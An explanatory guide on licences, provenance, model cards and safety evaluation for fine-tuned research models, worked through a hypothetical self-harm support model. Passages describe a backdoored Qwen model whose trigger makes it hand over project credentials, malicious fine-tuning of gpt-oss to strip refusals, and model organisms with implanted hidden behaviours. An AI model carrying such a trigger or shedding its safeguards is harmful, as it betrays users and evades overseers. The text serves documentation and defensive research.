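In March 2023, Stanford researchers made Alpaca by fine-tuning Meta's first LLaMA model on about 52,000 instructions and answers generated with an OpenAI model. They allowed only academic use because OpenAI's terms prohibited developing competing models, LLaMA had a non-commercial licence, and Alpaca lacked adequate safety measures.

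A non-commercial restriction on chatbot-generated examples is probably weaker than it looks. ERCIM News, a European computer science magazine, points out that output without enough human input falls outside copyright and so cannot be under a Creative Commons licence. A researcher who puts CC BY-NC on thousands of chatbot answers may be able to protect the prompts that people wrote and the selection of examples, but not the answers.

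The provider's contract usually doesn't bind someone who later downloads the outputs from a public repository. Henderson and Lemley, who doubt that copyright protects weights, think that clauses against competition are even less likely to hold up in US courts than clauses against harmful use. A cautious researcher would still avoid asking a colleague to collect outputs as a way around the terms.

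"Competing" is also vague. A general chatbot fine-tuned on another chatbot's answers plainly competes with it, but a model that only detects one kind of jailbreak probably doesn't, unless the provider also sells a detector. The exact wording matters because some providers forbid only developing rivals, while others restrict training more broadly.

Anthropic made the best-known complaint about distillation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026). It accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It alleged that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which would make useful training data. It also alleged that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic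 to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Anthropic attributed the campaigns using IP addresses, request metadata and similar evidence, most of which outsiders cannot check. It said the campaigns breached its terms of service and its regional restrictions, since it doesn't sell Claude in China. It did not allege copyright infringement, and it called distillation in general "a widely used and legitimate training method".

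Lichtenberg (2026) placed the accusation within a long debate about the line between fraud and standard industry practice. Many authors will find it hard to sympathise with a company that trained on their books without asking. The legal claims do differ, because Anthropic's customers accepted its terms, while a novelist has no comparable agreement with the people who train on her work. This may give Anthropic a claim, but it hardly shows that the arrangement is fair.

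Anthropic also argued on safety grounds that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that the danger multiplies if developers publish the weights. This is plausible, since a developer collecting coding answers has no need to collect refusals, but the statement includes no test of a distilled model.

Buying access in its own name and collecting 5,000 answers is very different from running thousands of false accounts, but a safety group that does so may still face stricter checks. Anthropic has tightened checks on educational accounts and security research programmes, which the company identified as common routes for fraud. The clause on competing models also applies to honest customers, so a group planning a release should ask for written permission if the wording is unclear. These restrictions don't affect hh-rlhf, which contains replies from Anthropic's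 models, because Anthropic itself published them under the MIT licence.

### A worked example

Suppose a university group in Boston fine-tunes an Apache 2.0 base model to give better answers to people who mention self-harm. The group trains on 40,000 rated comparisons under the MIT licence, 10,000 forum answers under CC BY-SA, 3,000 volunteer-written dialogues under CC BY-NC, and 8,000 answers from a commercial chatbot whose terms forbid training competing models. It wants to merge everything into one set of weights and upload it with `license: mit`.

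The base model's Apache licence requires the group to include the licence and notices and to state its changes. The group could license its own contribution under MIT, but nobody can separate that contribution from the base in merged weights, so `apache-2.0` is the more informative label.

The share-alike and non-commercial data are harder to deal with. A US lawyer would probably advise that the training was fair use and that the weights contain none of the text, in which case neither licence restricts the release. On the strictest reading, the merged model is an adaptation of both datasets. CC BY-SA would then require the group to let everyone use the model commercially, while CC BY-NC would forbid it to give that permission for the volunteers' work, so the group would need permission from one set of authors to publish the model.

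The group can reduce this uncertainty by testing for memorisation, for example by giving the model the opening words of each training dialogue and counting how often it continues with the original text. If the model recites some dialogues, the group can remove duplicates, train for fewer passes through the data, or drop those dialogues and restart the fine-tuning. A clean result wouldn't prove that the model has memorised nothing, but the group would be in a much better position than if it hadn't checked.

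The chatbot answers raise a contract question, and the group can't claim that it never saw the terms. A free assistant for people in distress might count as a competitor to a general chatbot. The easiest solution is to regenerate the 8,000 answers with an open-weight model released under MIT or Apache 2.0, since neither licence restricts outputs.

It would also be worth training a second version without the volunteers' dialogues. If removing these 3,000 of about 60,000 examples makes no measurable difference, the group can publish that version and avoid the dispute. Otherwise, it can ask the volunteers for permission, and they may well agree once they know what the model is for.

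### When the data are published too

Other researchers will want the training data to check the results. The legal position on publishing the data is clearer than on releasing the weights, and in most respects stricter, because publishing a dataset undeniably involves copying it.

| Material | Publishing the weights only | Publishing the data as well |
|---|---|---|
| MIT comparisons | Probably no duty if no text survives; including the notice is a cheap precaution | Must include the MIT notice |
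| CC BY-SA answers | Disputed; on the strictest reading the model must be CC BY-SA | Must credit the authors and keep adapted versions under CC BY-SA |
| CC BY-NC dialogues | Disputed; on the strictest reading the model must be non-commercial | Must credit the authors; recipients may use the dialogues only non-commercially |
| Chatbot answers | Possible breach of contract by the group that generated them | The same risk, and other people can now train on the answers |

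Fair use is also a weaker defence for releasing the data than for releasing the model, because a copy of the volunteers' dialogues replaces the original and a model trained on them doesn't. The research exceptions in Britain and the EU don't allow general republication either, and in the EU the compiler of a dataset may be able to object under the database right even if the individual items are free to use.

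The group should therefore keep the sources in separate files, each with its own licence and credits. Placing works side by side doesn't make them adaptations of each other. Rewriting the forum answers into a new format might create an adaptation, so the rewritten file should stay under CC BY-SA.

If the group can't republish some of the data, it can publish instructions for rebuilding the dataset, such as links, item numbers and the code that selected the items. LAION, a German non-profit, published billions of image links with captions rather than the images themselves. A Hamburg court ruled in 2024 that LAION could lawfully copy a photographer's picture to check it against its caption. Rebuilt datasets can differ from the original because authors delete posts and websites disappear, so another group following the instructions two years later may get noticeably different data.

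## What should a model card say about training data and origins?

The university group in Boston that fine-tuned a model to answer people who mention self-harm has to describe the base model and training data in the model card, because people who download the weights can't work these out from them. The 2018 proposal for model cards included a heading for training data but accepted very general answers. The card for a fine-tuned research model needs more detail, because the model's behaviour depends on both the base model and a small set of selected examples.

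### The base model

The card should name the base model's repository and exact revision. On Hugging Face, the revision is identified by a commit hash, a string of characters that refers to one state of the repository. Developers sometimes replace a model's files without changing its name, so a second team may unknowingly start from different files, get different results and blame the method. The licence can also depend on the version, as it does for DeepSeek V3.

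The group should also say whether it started from a raw pretrained model or one the developer had already tuned for conversation. Conversational versions have usually had safety training, so anyone studying how fine-tuning affects refusals needs to know which one the group used.

### The data and how the group mixed them

For each dataset, the card should give the version, source, licence, size and filtering. Suppose the Boston group has replaced the commercial chatbot's answers with text from an open-weight model, and the volunteers have agreed to the release. It then trains in two stages. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate example answers, and preference training teaches it to favour the better of two answers. Its table might look like this:

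| Source | Version | Licence | Examples | Use in training | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum answers | Download of 3 March 2026 | CC BY-SA 4.0 | 10,000 | One third of supervised stage | Removed usernames and links |
| Volunteers' dialogues | 1.2 | CC BY-NC 4.0, plus authors' permission | 3,000 | One third of supervised stage | None |
| Synthetic answers | Generated in May 2026 | Apache 2.0 | 8,000 | One third of supervised stage | Removed refusals |
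| Rated comparisons | Commit `a41c…` | MIT | 40,000 | All of preference stage | Removed duplicates |

The version matters because a dataset can change while its name stays the same.

The group also needs to state the mixing proportions, which may differ from the sizes of the datasets. The volunteers wrote 14% of the examples for the supervised stage, but their dialogues make up a third of the training because the group's software draws equally from the three sources. If that stage uses 63,000 draws, each dialogue appears seven times and each forum answer about twice. This gives the volunteers' style more influence than it would have if the software sampled in proportion to dataset size, and makes the model more likely to memorise their words.

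Filtering can change a model's behaviour as much as the choice of dataset. Here the group deleted every synthetic answer in which the generating model refused to help, so the finished model may refuse less often. A reader who saw only the dataset's name would not know why.

For synthetic data, the card should name the model that wrote the text, its version and the prompts. The generating model's terms may restrict what the group can do, and its traits can pass to the new model even through text that looks harmless. In a 2025 experiment by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues, a model that had been given a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model fine-tuned on those numbers developed the same preference. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different base models, which is another reason for the card to name both base models.

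### Training method and sensitive content

The same data can produce opposite results under different methods, as Anthropic warned about hh-rlhf. The card should state the method for each training stage, whether the group trained an adapter or all the weights, the number of passes through the data, the learning rate and the random seed. Publishing the training software's configuration file is the easiest way to do this accurately.

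The forum answers contain health information about people who probably never expected a researcher to read them. Removing usernames protects them only partly, because anyone who gets the model to repeat a distinctive sentence can search for it online and find the post. The group should explain what personal information it looked for, how it removed it, whether people consented and whom they can ask to remove their posts from later versions.

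If the training data includes harmful content, the card should state its kind, amount and purpose. The purpose matters because the same five hundred descriptions of self-harm methods could teach a classifier to recognise such material or a chatbot to write it. If the group withholds any data, it should say so and explain why, since readers otherwise tend to assume the list of training data is complete.

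### What Hugging Face metadata can hold

Some of this information belongs in the metadata header, where software can use it. The Boston group's header might begin:

```
---
license: apache-2.0
base_model: example-org/base-7b-chat
base_model_relation: finetune
datasets:
  - example-lab/forum-answers
  - example-lab/volunteer-dialogues
  - example-lab/synthetic-answers
  - example-lab/rated-comparisons
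---
```

According to Hugging Face, publishers can set `base_model_relation` themselves instead of letting the site infer it. For a merge, the publisher lists two or more base models. Visitors can filter models by base model or dataset, so anyone who discovers private messages in a dataset can quickly find the models whose publishers declared it. A publisher who corrects a mistake in the weights can add a `new_version` line to the old card, and the site will then link to the latest version.

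The header has serious limits as a record of origins. The `base_model` and `datasets` fields take repository names, with no place for a revision, a proportion or each dataset's licence. The site links a dataset only if it is available there. A Hugging Face course shows the header of camembert-base, a French language model, which lists the MIT licence and one dataset, `oscar`. OSCAR is a multilingual collection of web text with several releases, so the name does not identify the exact text. The group should put its full table in the body of the card and use the header as an index to it.

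### Heritage and alignment provenance

Chae and colleagues propose a safety card with two sections on a model's origins. The heritage section covers every model that influenced the new one, including models whose weights the developer never used. Developers first record the base model and checkpoint, any further pretraining and its token count, any merging, and changes to the architecture.

Developers then name every other model that influenced theirs and tick how: by writing training examples, through distillation, as a source of preferences to imitate, or by giving feedback. A separate box covers models used only for evaluation. Developers also indicate whether the influence affected capabilities, style, refusals or safety norms, and estimate the proportion of training data that came from other models. For the Boston group, this would be 8,000 of 61,000 examples, or 13%, although those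 examples make up a third of the supervised stage.

Chae and colleagues want these details because users otherwise can't tell whether a model's refusals reflect its developer's decisions or behaviour learned from another company's chatbot. The template also asks developers to state what they cannot determine, such as exactly which biases came from a proprietary model they used to write examples.

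The alignment-provenance section describes how the developer shaped the model's behaviour. For each stage used, such as supervised fine-tuning, preference training or safety-specific tuning, the developer states where the feedback came from. If another AI model scored the answers, the developer names it, compares its capability with the new model's, and gives the proportion of its judgements that people checked. These details are useful because a model learns its judge's mistakes. For example, a judge that rewards every answer with a helpline number could teach the Boston group's model to paste in the number and ignore what the person wrote.

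The template has three weaknesses for research releases. First, it includes a question about whether the developer has verified copyright compliance, with the possible answers "yes", "partially" and "no". Few researchers can honestly tick "yes" when courts disagree about the law, and "no" could look like an admission of wrongdoing. A description of what the group checked would be better. Second, the template links to a separate data card instead of including a table of individual datasets. Third, the listed stages are designed for developers trying to make a model safer, so the makers of a model organism would have to add a stage for the training that made it misbehave.

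Its rule for derivative models is sensible. Developers may refer to the base model's safety card but may not copy it verbatim, and they must add their own changes to the heritage section. Without this rule, the Boston group could publish the base developer's account of safety training that the group's own fine-tuning had weakened.

### Datasheets and bills of materials

Timnit Gebru, who also co-wrote the model card paper, and several colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018. A datasheet answers questions about a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning, recommended uses, distribution and maintenance. Several questions concern the people involved, including whether they consented and how much the workers were paid.

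A model card rarely has room to document a dataset in full, and several models may share one dataset. The Boston group could write a datasheet for the dialogues it commissioned from volunteers and link to it from the card of every model it trains on them. For a dataset made by others, it only needs to link to their documentation and describe its own changes.

An AI bill of materials adapts the software bill of materials, an inventory of a program's components and their licences that companies use to check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, distinguish an AI bill of materials from a model card by purpose. A card mainly tells people about a model's behaviour and intended use, while a bill of materials lists the model's identity, datasets, licences, dependencies and references in fields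 that software can compare across thousands of models.

One common format is CycloneDX, which can be written as JSON. The security organisation OWASP offers a free tool that takes the name of a Hugging Face model, collects what its repository contains and produces a CycloneDX file with a completeness score out of 100. Erfan and colleagues ran it on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. Every file had the required structure, but many of the AI-specific fields were empty because publishers hadn't recorded the information.

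Software can record these facts more reliably during training than a researcher can afterwards. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, a system that records the datasets, environment and file hashes as training happens and signs the result. Another system, AICert, uses secure hardware to link a model to its training configuration and the hashes of its datasets. For most small groups, a script that saves the dataset versions and settings with each training run would be enough.

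### Hashes, signatures and origin

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, which is 64 characters long for the common function SHA-256. Changing a single weight in the file produces a completely different string. If the hash of a downloaded file matches the published hash, the user can be confident that the file is the one that was published. But an intruder who can replace the file on a web page can probably replace the hash beside it too.

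A digital signature makes this kind of substitution detectable. The publisher signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the corresponding public key. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group that works on security standards, sets out a procedure for models:

1. The publisher calculates a hash for every file, or for each part of a very large file.
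2. It lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest.
3. The user checks the signature, recalculates the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the list.

The coalition prefers one manifest for the whole model because separate signatures are harder to manage and can become inconsistent. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from C2PA, a standards body that developed a way to record the history of media files, instead suggests provenance information for each of a model's files. A manifest can also list a dataset as an ingredient. For a small safety release, one manifest that includes the weights, tokenizer, licence and model card seems simpler. If somebody uploads the weights with a rewritten card, the altered card will fail the check.

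A publisher can also sign claims about how it made the model or how the model performed on a test. The signature proves who made the claim, but not that the claim is true. The coalition acknowledges this, and expects users to stop trusting publishers who turn out to have lied. Its claim that signing makes publishers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" goes too far, because signing a harmful model makes it easier to prove who released it.

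*Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA on 16 October 2026. The guidance advises companies to check a model's origin before testing it. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* quotes this advice: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". The guidance also advises companies to record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk.

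Testing is not enough because it can miss a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The security company ProjectDiscovery put one into Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. When the company ran the model in a coding tool, the trigger made the model hand over the project's credentials. A tester might see nothing unusual on other inputs. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are more than three quadrillion possible three-token triggers, which is too many to test. A separate attack by Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe changed only about 0.02% of a model's parameters.

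If ProjectDiscovery signed its altered model, the signature would be valid. Users therefore have to know whose signature to expect, so the Boston group should publish its public key somewhere other than the model's repository, such as the university's website. Hashes stop matching after any further fine-tuning or quantization, so they can identify a renamed exact copy of a model organism, but not a modified one.

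Comparing weights can sometimes establish a model's ancestry when hashes can't, because fine-tuned weights usually stay close to those of the base model. This would be a good way to check a disputed release such as Rakuten AI 3.0. It also helps because, as Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* (2026) explains, a publisher's name and country don't reveal everything in its model. Some of NVIDIA's Nemotron models, for example, are built on Qwen weights. Cisco suggests that buyers ask for a bill of materials and combine it with technical checks. Comparing weights to check the base model is much easier than checking which texts a publisher used.

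### When full disclosure is risky

The fear that disclosure invites lawsuits is well founded. Meta's paper on its first LLaMA model, published in February 2023, listed Books3 as a source of training data, and writers who sued Meta that July cited the paper. The Llama 2 paper, published later that month, described its training data only as coming from publicly available sources.

A safety group has less reason to follow Meta's example. It usually trains on a few datasets whose compilers want credit, and its researchers need others to be able to check their work. Hiding a source doesn't make its use lawful, and a court can order the group to reveal it. In the United States, deliberate concealment could also help a plaintiff argue that the infringement was wilful, which allows much higher statutory damages. If a group is afraid to name a dataset, it should get legal advice before training on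 it.

Trade secrets matter more to companies than to universities, although a university may have promised to keep a partner's data confidential. A company that won't reveal its exact recipe can still name the base model and the models that generated any synthetic data, and give the broad types of data, their approximate shares and the collection dates. Chae and colleagues also consider the objection that disclosure rules impose costs and bury useful facts under trivial ones, as critics say of privacy notices. They reply that model card readers are technically capable and that their template tries to limit the detail. This is only partly convincing, since the template has dozens of boxes and a researcher with one adapter and one public dataset could leave out most of them. EU law separately requires some developers to publish a summary of their training data.

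The third objection, that disclosure can spread hazardous data, is strongest for material that would help someone cause harm. A group that removed dangerous biology papers from its training data shouldn't publish the list of removed papers, because the list would help people find them. The group can still describe the topic, the number of documents, the filtering method in general terms and an estimate of how often the filter made mistakes.

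If the Boston group had also trained on hazardous conversations, its card could say:

> Withheld: 1,200 conversations, about 2% of the training examples, written by staff between January and March 2026. They contain detailed descriptions of self-harm methods. Staff removed names and near-duplicates. Qualified researchers can apply for access through the university. SHA-256 of the archive: `9c1e…`

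The hash does not reveal the conversations, but it lets a reviewer who later gets access to the file confirm that the group hasn't replaced it since publishing the card. The reviewer would still need the training records, or a new training run, to check that the group trained on that file.

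## What should a model card say about evaluation, intended use and hazards?

The Boston group deleted every refusal from its synthetic training data, so readers of its training table may suspect that the model answers requests it should refuse. The group can settle the question only by testing the model, and the card has to describe the test in enough detail for others to repeat it.

### What makes a result usable

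Outside researchers can do little with a figure such as "94% safe" unless the model card also gives the name and version of the test, the prompts or a link to them, the system prompt (the standing instruction a developer puts before the user's message), and the sampling settings. Sampling settings matter because a language model normally picks each word partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

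Some settings greatly affect the score. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists results at three levels of reasoning effort, which influence how long the model works on a problem before answering. On the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, the larger model scored 56.3% at the low level and 95.8% at the high level, both without tools. A reader who saw only one of these scores, without the level, would badly misjudge the model.

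The number of prompts determines how far a reader can trust a percentage. If a model complies with 5 harmful requests out of 20, the measured rate is 25%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 47%. A model that refuses all 200 requests in a test might still comply with nearly 2% of similar ones.

The card should also say who or what judged the answers. A program that counts phrases such as "I can't help" will misjudge a model that apologises and then gives the instructions anyway. Many researchers use another AI model as the grader. If so, the card should give the grader's version and instructions, and the result of a human check of its grades.

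The group should also run the same tests on the base model. Otherwise readers cannot tell whether the fine-tuning caused a problem or the base model already had it.

### A worked example

Suppose the Boston group sends the same 200 harmful requests, once each, to its model and to the base model. Its model complies with 46 (23%) and the base model with 3 (1.5%).

The group cares about all the harmful requests people might send, and these 200 are only a sample. A 95% interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson method, which works for rates close to zero, gives about 18% to 29% for the fine-tuned model and about 0.5% to 4% for the base model. The simpler formula in many textbooks would give the base model an impossible lower limit below zero.

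The two intervals are far apart, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. Writing that the new model complies "fifteen times as often" would be unwise, though, because that ratio depends on only three compliant answers from the base model. If the base model had complied with six requests, the ratio would have been less than eight.

Grading errors also matter more for the base model. If the grader mistakes 1% of refusals for compliance, it will wrongly count about two of the base model's answers as failures, which could be most of its three. The same error rate would barely change the fine-tuned model's 46, so the group should read all three of the base model's apparent failures.

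The group could also send each request ten times to see which ones sometimes get through, since an attacker can keep trying. If a request succeeds 5% of the time, someone who sends it 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one success. But the 2,000 answers to 200 requests would not be independent, so the group shouldn't calculate the interval as if they were.

The card could report the result like this:

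> On 4 June 2026 we sent this model (commit `7f2e…`) and its base model (commit `b81d…`) the same 200 harmful requests in English (version 1.2, in `eval/requests.jsonl`), once each, with no system prompt and at temperature 0.7. This model complied with 46 (23%, 95% interval 18–29%) and the base model with 3 (1.5%, 0.5–4%). An AI grader labelled the answers; `eval/README.md` gives its version and instructions. Two of us read 100 answers and disagreed with the grader on 4. We did not test other languages or longer conversations.

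A model that refused everything would score perfectly on this test but be useless to people in distress. The group should also count how often each model refuses harmless messages, such as a nurse's question about treating a patient's wounds.

### Safety after further fine-tuning

The 23% figure applies only to the weights as the group released them, so a card for an open-weight model should also report how well the model's safe behaviour survives further training.

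Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI studied how dangerous the larger model could become in the hands of a skilled attacker with at least a million dollars' worth of computing. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe training the model to stop refusing and to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, which they call malicious fine-tuning. They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

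Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss to refuse almost no unsafe requests, without reducing its general abilities. The maliciously fine-tuned model did worse overall than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold for dangerous capability. In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of four in-house tests and lost on the others. It did significantly better than the three open-weight models used for comparison on one of those tests, and roughly matched at least one of them on the rest. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but would not advance them substantially.

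This conclusion depends on what the researchers compared. They did not maliciously fine-tune the other open-weight models, so they underestimated how dangerous those models could become and probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added. They also used models available in the summer of 2025, and developers have released stronger ones since. A model card that makes this kind of claim should give the date of the comparison and name the models compared.

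OpenAI was also assessing its own product while deciding whether to launch it. It asked outside experts to comment on the method, and the model card lists the recommendations that OpenAI did not adopt. Very few developers publish such a list, but a small research group could easily do so after an informal review by colleagues.

The card reports the default model's safety results separately from those of the adversarially fine-tuned versions. Readers need both, because a model that refuses to answer can seem to lack knowledge it has. The released gpt-oss model scored zero on a set of written questions about biological risk because it refused to answer them. After malicious fine-tuning, it did better than the human experts.

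A university group can't spend a million dollars on this, but it can do a smaller version. The Boston group could fine-tune its model briefly on a harmless public dataset, as many users will, and send the 200 requests again. If it doesn't, the card should state that nobody has tested how further training affects the model's refusals.

Evaluation details matter most when the main claim is resistance to fine-tuning, as it is for some models trained on filtered data. A claim that a model resists relearning means little unless the card gives the number of training steps and examples the testers used. Unsuccessful safety measures are also worth reporting. For example, OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's original training, and Wallace and colleagues found that this had no substantial effect on its biology scores.

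### What a model organism's card should add

The card for a model organism should begin by saying that the model was trained to misbehave. Some people read only the first line, so a warning in the repository's name is also sensible. The card should then describe the implanted behaviour, what triggers it, how often it appears, what else the training changed, and which conclusions the model cannot support.

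A model card should report how often the model shows its trained behaviour, both with and without the trigger. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, built medical models with deliberate demographic biases, one of which favours a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. They tested that model on medical questions where the patient is a woman and on matching questions where the patient is not. A model that diagnosed everyone with arthritis would get a perfect score on the first set but would be useless for studying bias against women.

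Wang and colleagues argue that researchers should also check whether a model organism keeps its base model's abilities and whether its answers and internal activity still look natural. They reviewed eleven earlier projects and found that all had reported how often the target behaviour appeared, but only four had reported a test of general knowledge, and none had fully reported the quality of ordinary conversation.

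*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes two model organisms with the same implanted quirk about baking cakes. Both showed the quirk about 71% of the time, but in an ordinary conversation one answered normally and the other kept repeating itself. Model cards that gave only the 71% figure would make the two look equally good.

Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* describes similar damage in several public collections, including AuditBench, a set of models with hidden behaviours that researchers practise finding. One AuditBench model correctly wrote its reasoning between special markers only 56% of the time, compared with 100% for its base model. Some of the models also leaked their training documents. Of 18,584 responses, 15.2% mentioned a fictional AI system or laboratory from those documents, often when the question was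 unrelated to AI.

Arcadia Alignment presented this as an informal note on two or three weeks' work, and the replies were critical. A member of the AuditBench team said the team had deliberately trained the models without reasoning, using a new conversation format, which probably explained the broken reasoning. Another researcher thought most of the losses on standard tests were small or expected. For example, a model trained to be poetic will follow precise instructions less well.

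Both objections are reasonable, and both are reasons to write a better card. If an organism needs a particular conversation format, the card should specify it and warn that other formats will give misleading results. If the makers expected a loss of ability, they can report its size and explain why it doesn't matter for their purpose. Arcadia Alignment makes a useful distinction between two purposes. An organism with extreme behaviour can be a good test of a safety technique, because it is close to the worst case the technique would face. Researchers who want to understand how a behaviour arises need an organism that is otherwise as normal as possible.

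### What an organism cannot show

Hidden behaviour may be far easier to find in a model organism than in a model that acquired it through ordinary training. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues showed this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They compared 33 organisms, built from seven models, with their originals. They ran both versions on thousands of unrelated web passages and measured the average difference in their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

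They then translated these differences into words. For a model trained to love cats, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although the web passages had nothing to do with cats. An AI agent given this information identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms, compared with 39% for an agent that could send 50 messages to the models but had no access to the activation results. Another AI model graded the agents' answers, which adds some uncertainty, but the gap is large.

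The traces seem to come from training on a narrow set of similar examples. Minder and colleagues found few or none after the broad training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. A researcher who tests a new detection method only on model organisms like these may therefore overestimate how well it works.

The damage that Wang and colleagues describe can instead make a tool look less effective than it is. They tried the logit lens, which shows the words a model's internal activity points towards, on 19 of the organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery*. It revealed the quirk more clearly in organisms that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76), so a researcher who tried it only on badly damaged organisms might underestimate it. All 19 came from one small model, but Wang and colleagues found a similar link when they retrained 80 organisms from another collection.

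Researchers don't yet agree on how to make model organisms more realistic. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated text as possible without losing the target behaviour. This greatly reduced the traces, though some models then learned the target behaviour less well. Wang and colleagues found that mixing in ordinary conversations sometimes made an organism worse at conversation, so they advise against doing it arbitrarily and prefer to average the organism's weights with the base model's. For an adapter, this only requires changing one scaling setting. That setting also changes how strong the implanted behaviour is, so the card should state its value.

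With invented numbers, the opening of a card for an arthritis model might read:

> This is a model organism. We trained it to give biased diagnoses, so nobody should use it for medical advice. It wrongly chose rheumatoid arthritis in 164 of 200 cases about women, and in 14 of the same cases when we changed only the patient's sex to male. The base model made this error in 12 and 11 cases, respectively. The model's answers in ordinary conversation are slightly worse than the base model's (7.1 against 7.6 out of 10 on MT-Bench, scored by an AI judge). These results do not show how often medical models become biased in normal training, or whether a method that finds this bias would also find one that arose by accident.

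The last sentence is the most likely to be missing, because researchers usually put such limits in the paper. Other people then download the model without reading the paper.

### Intended, out-of-scope and prohibited uses

An intended use is one the developers built the model for and, ideally, tested. An out-of-scope use is one they haven't tested or expect the model to perform badly at. A prohibited use is one that the licence, a binding policy or the law forbids. The Boston group has released its model under Apache 2.0, so it can describe intended and out-of-scope uses in the card but cannot use the card to prohibit anything.

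OpenAI's card for gpt-oss reports that the larger model nearly matches o3 on a test of health conversations, then states that the models are "not intended for the diagnosis or treatment of disease". This clear out-of-scope statement is useful because it directly follows a good result that might tempt a clinic to use the models that way. A clinic that did so would not breach the Apache licence, although it might have to comply with medical device law.

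Many cards contain vaguer statements. Chae and colleagues criticise warnings such as "may generate harmful content", because they do not explain what the developer tested or when the model fails. The Boston group could improve some common wordings as follows, again with invented results:

| Poor wording | Problem | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| "For research use only." | Sounds like a rule, but the licence allows any use | "We built this model for research on conversations about self-harm. We have not tested it with the public." |
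| "May generate harmful content." | True of almost every model | "It complied with 46 of 200 harmful requests, compared with 3 for the base model." |
| "Not for medical use." | Doesn't explain which uses are risky or why | "Do not rely on it to recognise an emergency. It missed 9 of 60 messages from people in immediate danger." |
| "Users must not remove the safeguards." | Contradicts the licence's permission to modify the model | "Further training may weaken the refusals. Repeat our tests afterwards." |

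A model card can't list every unsuitable use, so it should focus on the ones people are likely to try. For a model that answers people who mention self-harm, these include running it as an unsupervised crisis line and using it with children or in untested languages.

The card should also list the protections that a company's own chatbot would have but the weights lack, such as message filters. OpenAI warns gpt-oss users that they may need to add their own safeguards.

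### The safety card template's evaluation fields

In addition to its heritage fields, the template from Chae and colleagues has a section on how the model behaved in tests. Developers describe its response to five kinds of misuse:

- direct harmful requests
- reworded or indirect requests
- requests presented as role-play or fiction
- conversations that become more harmful over several turns
- jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training

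They also give the size of the test set, the date, and whether people or an AI model judged the answers. There are tick boxes for subjects such as medical advice, child safety and self-harm. The Boston group would tick whether its model refuses to explain methods of self-harm, replies supportively to someone in crisis, and suggests emergency services when appropriate.

Developers who have tested whether fine-tuning can bypass the safeguards also state how much effort it took and which method worked best. Developers then list known failures and what they did not test. In a notice to people who build on the model, they explain that the results apply only to this exact release and recommend at least a quick rerun of the main safety tests after any further fine-tuning.

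These fields are much better than a general warning, but the tick boxes are ambiguous. An empty box beside "resists role-play jailbreaks" could mean that the model failed or that nobody tested it. A tick could mean that the model resisted 60% of attempts or 99%. The section also has no place for the system prompt, the sampling settings or the uncertainty, and it reduces the comparison with the base model to another tick box. The Boston group could fill in the template but would still need to add a paragraph with the 46 and the 3.

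Developers can also choose tests that flatter their models. Chae and colleagues acknowledge this and the risk of "safetywashing", in which an organisation reports measures that look impressive but have little to do with safety. They suggest outside audits and checks by hosting sites. A small group can make selective reporting harder by publishing its test code and all model answers except dangerous ones.

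*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten model cards with published guidelines on AI ethics. In this small sample, omissions were a more common problem than false claims. Six cards assessed the risks of using the model, but only one explained what its developers had done to reduce harm. Earlier studies had singled out five of the ten for praise.

### Whether detailed hazard reports help attackers

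A model card that explains exactly how a model fails may help people who want to cause those failures. The clearest example is the template's question about the most effective way to bypass the safeguards, since a full answer would tell readers how to do it.

Wallace and colleagues considered this problem when they published their study. They decided that the benefits of openness outweighed the risk because they described the method only in general terms and did not release the maliciously fine-tuned weights.

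The risk of publishing a result depends mainly on how much work it saves an attacker. Anyone with the Boston group's weights can send them 200 harmful requests in an afternoon, so publishing the 23% figure helps an attacker very little. The figure is much more useful to a charity that is considering the model and needs to decide whether to add a filter. A prompt that reliably defeats the safeguards saves an attacker more work, and it may also work on other companies' models. The group should report such a prompt privately to the affected developers before describing it in public.

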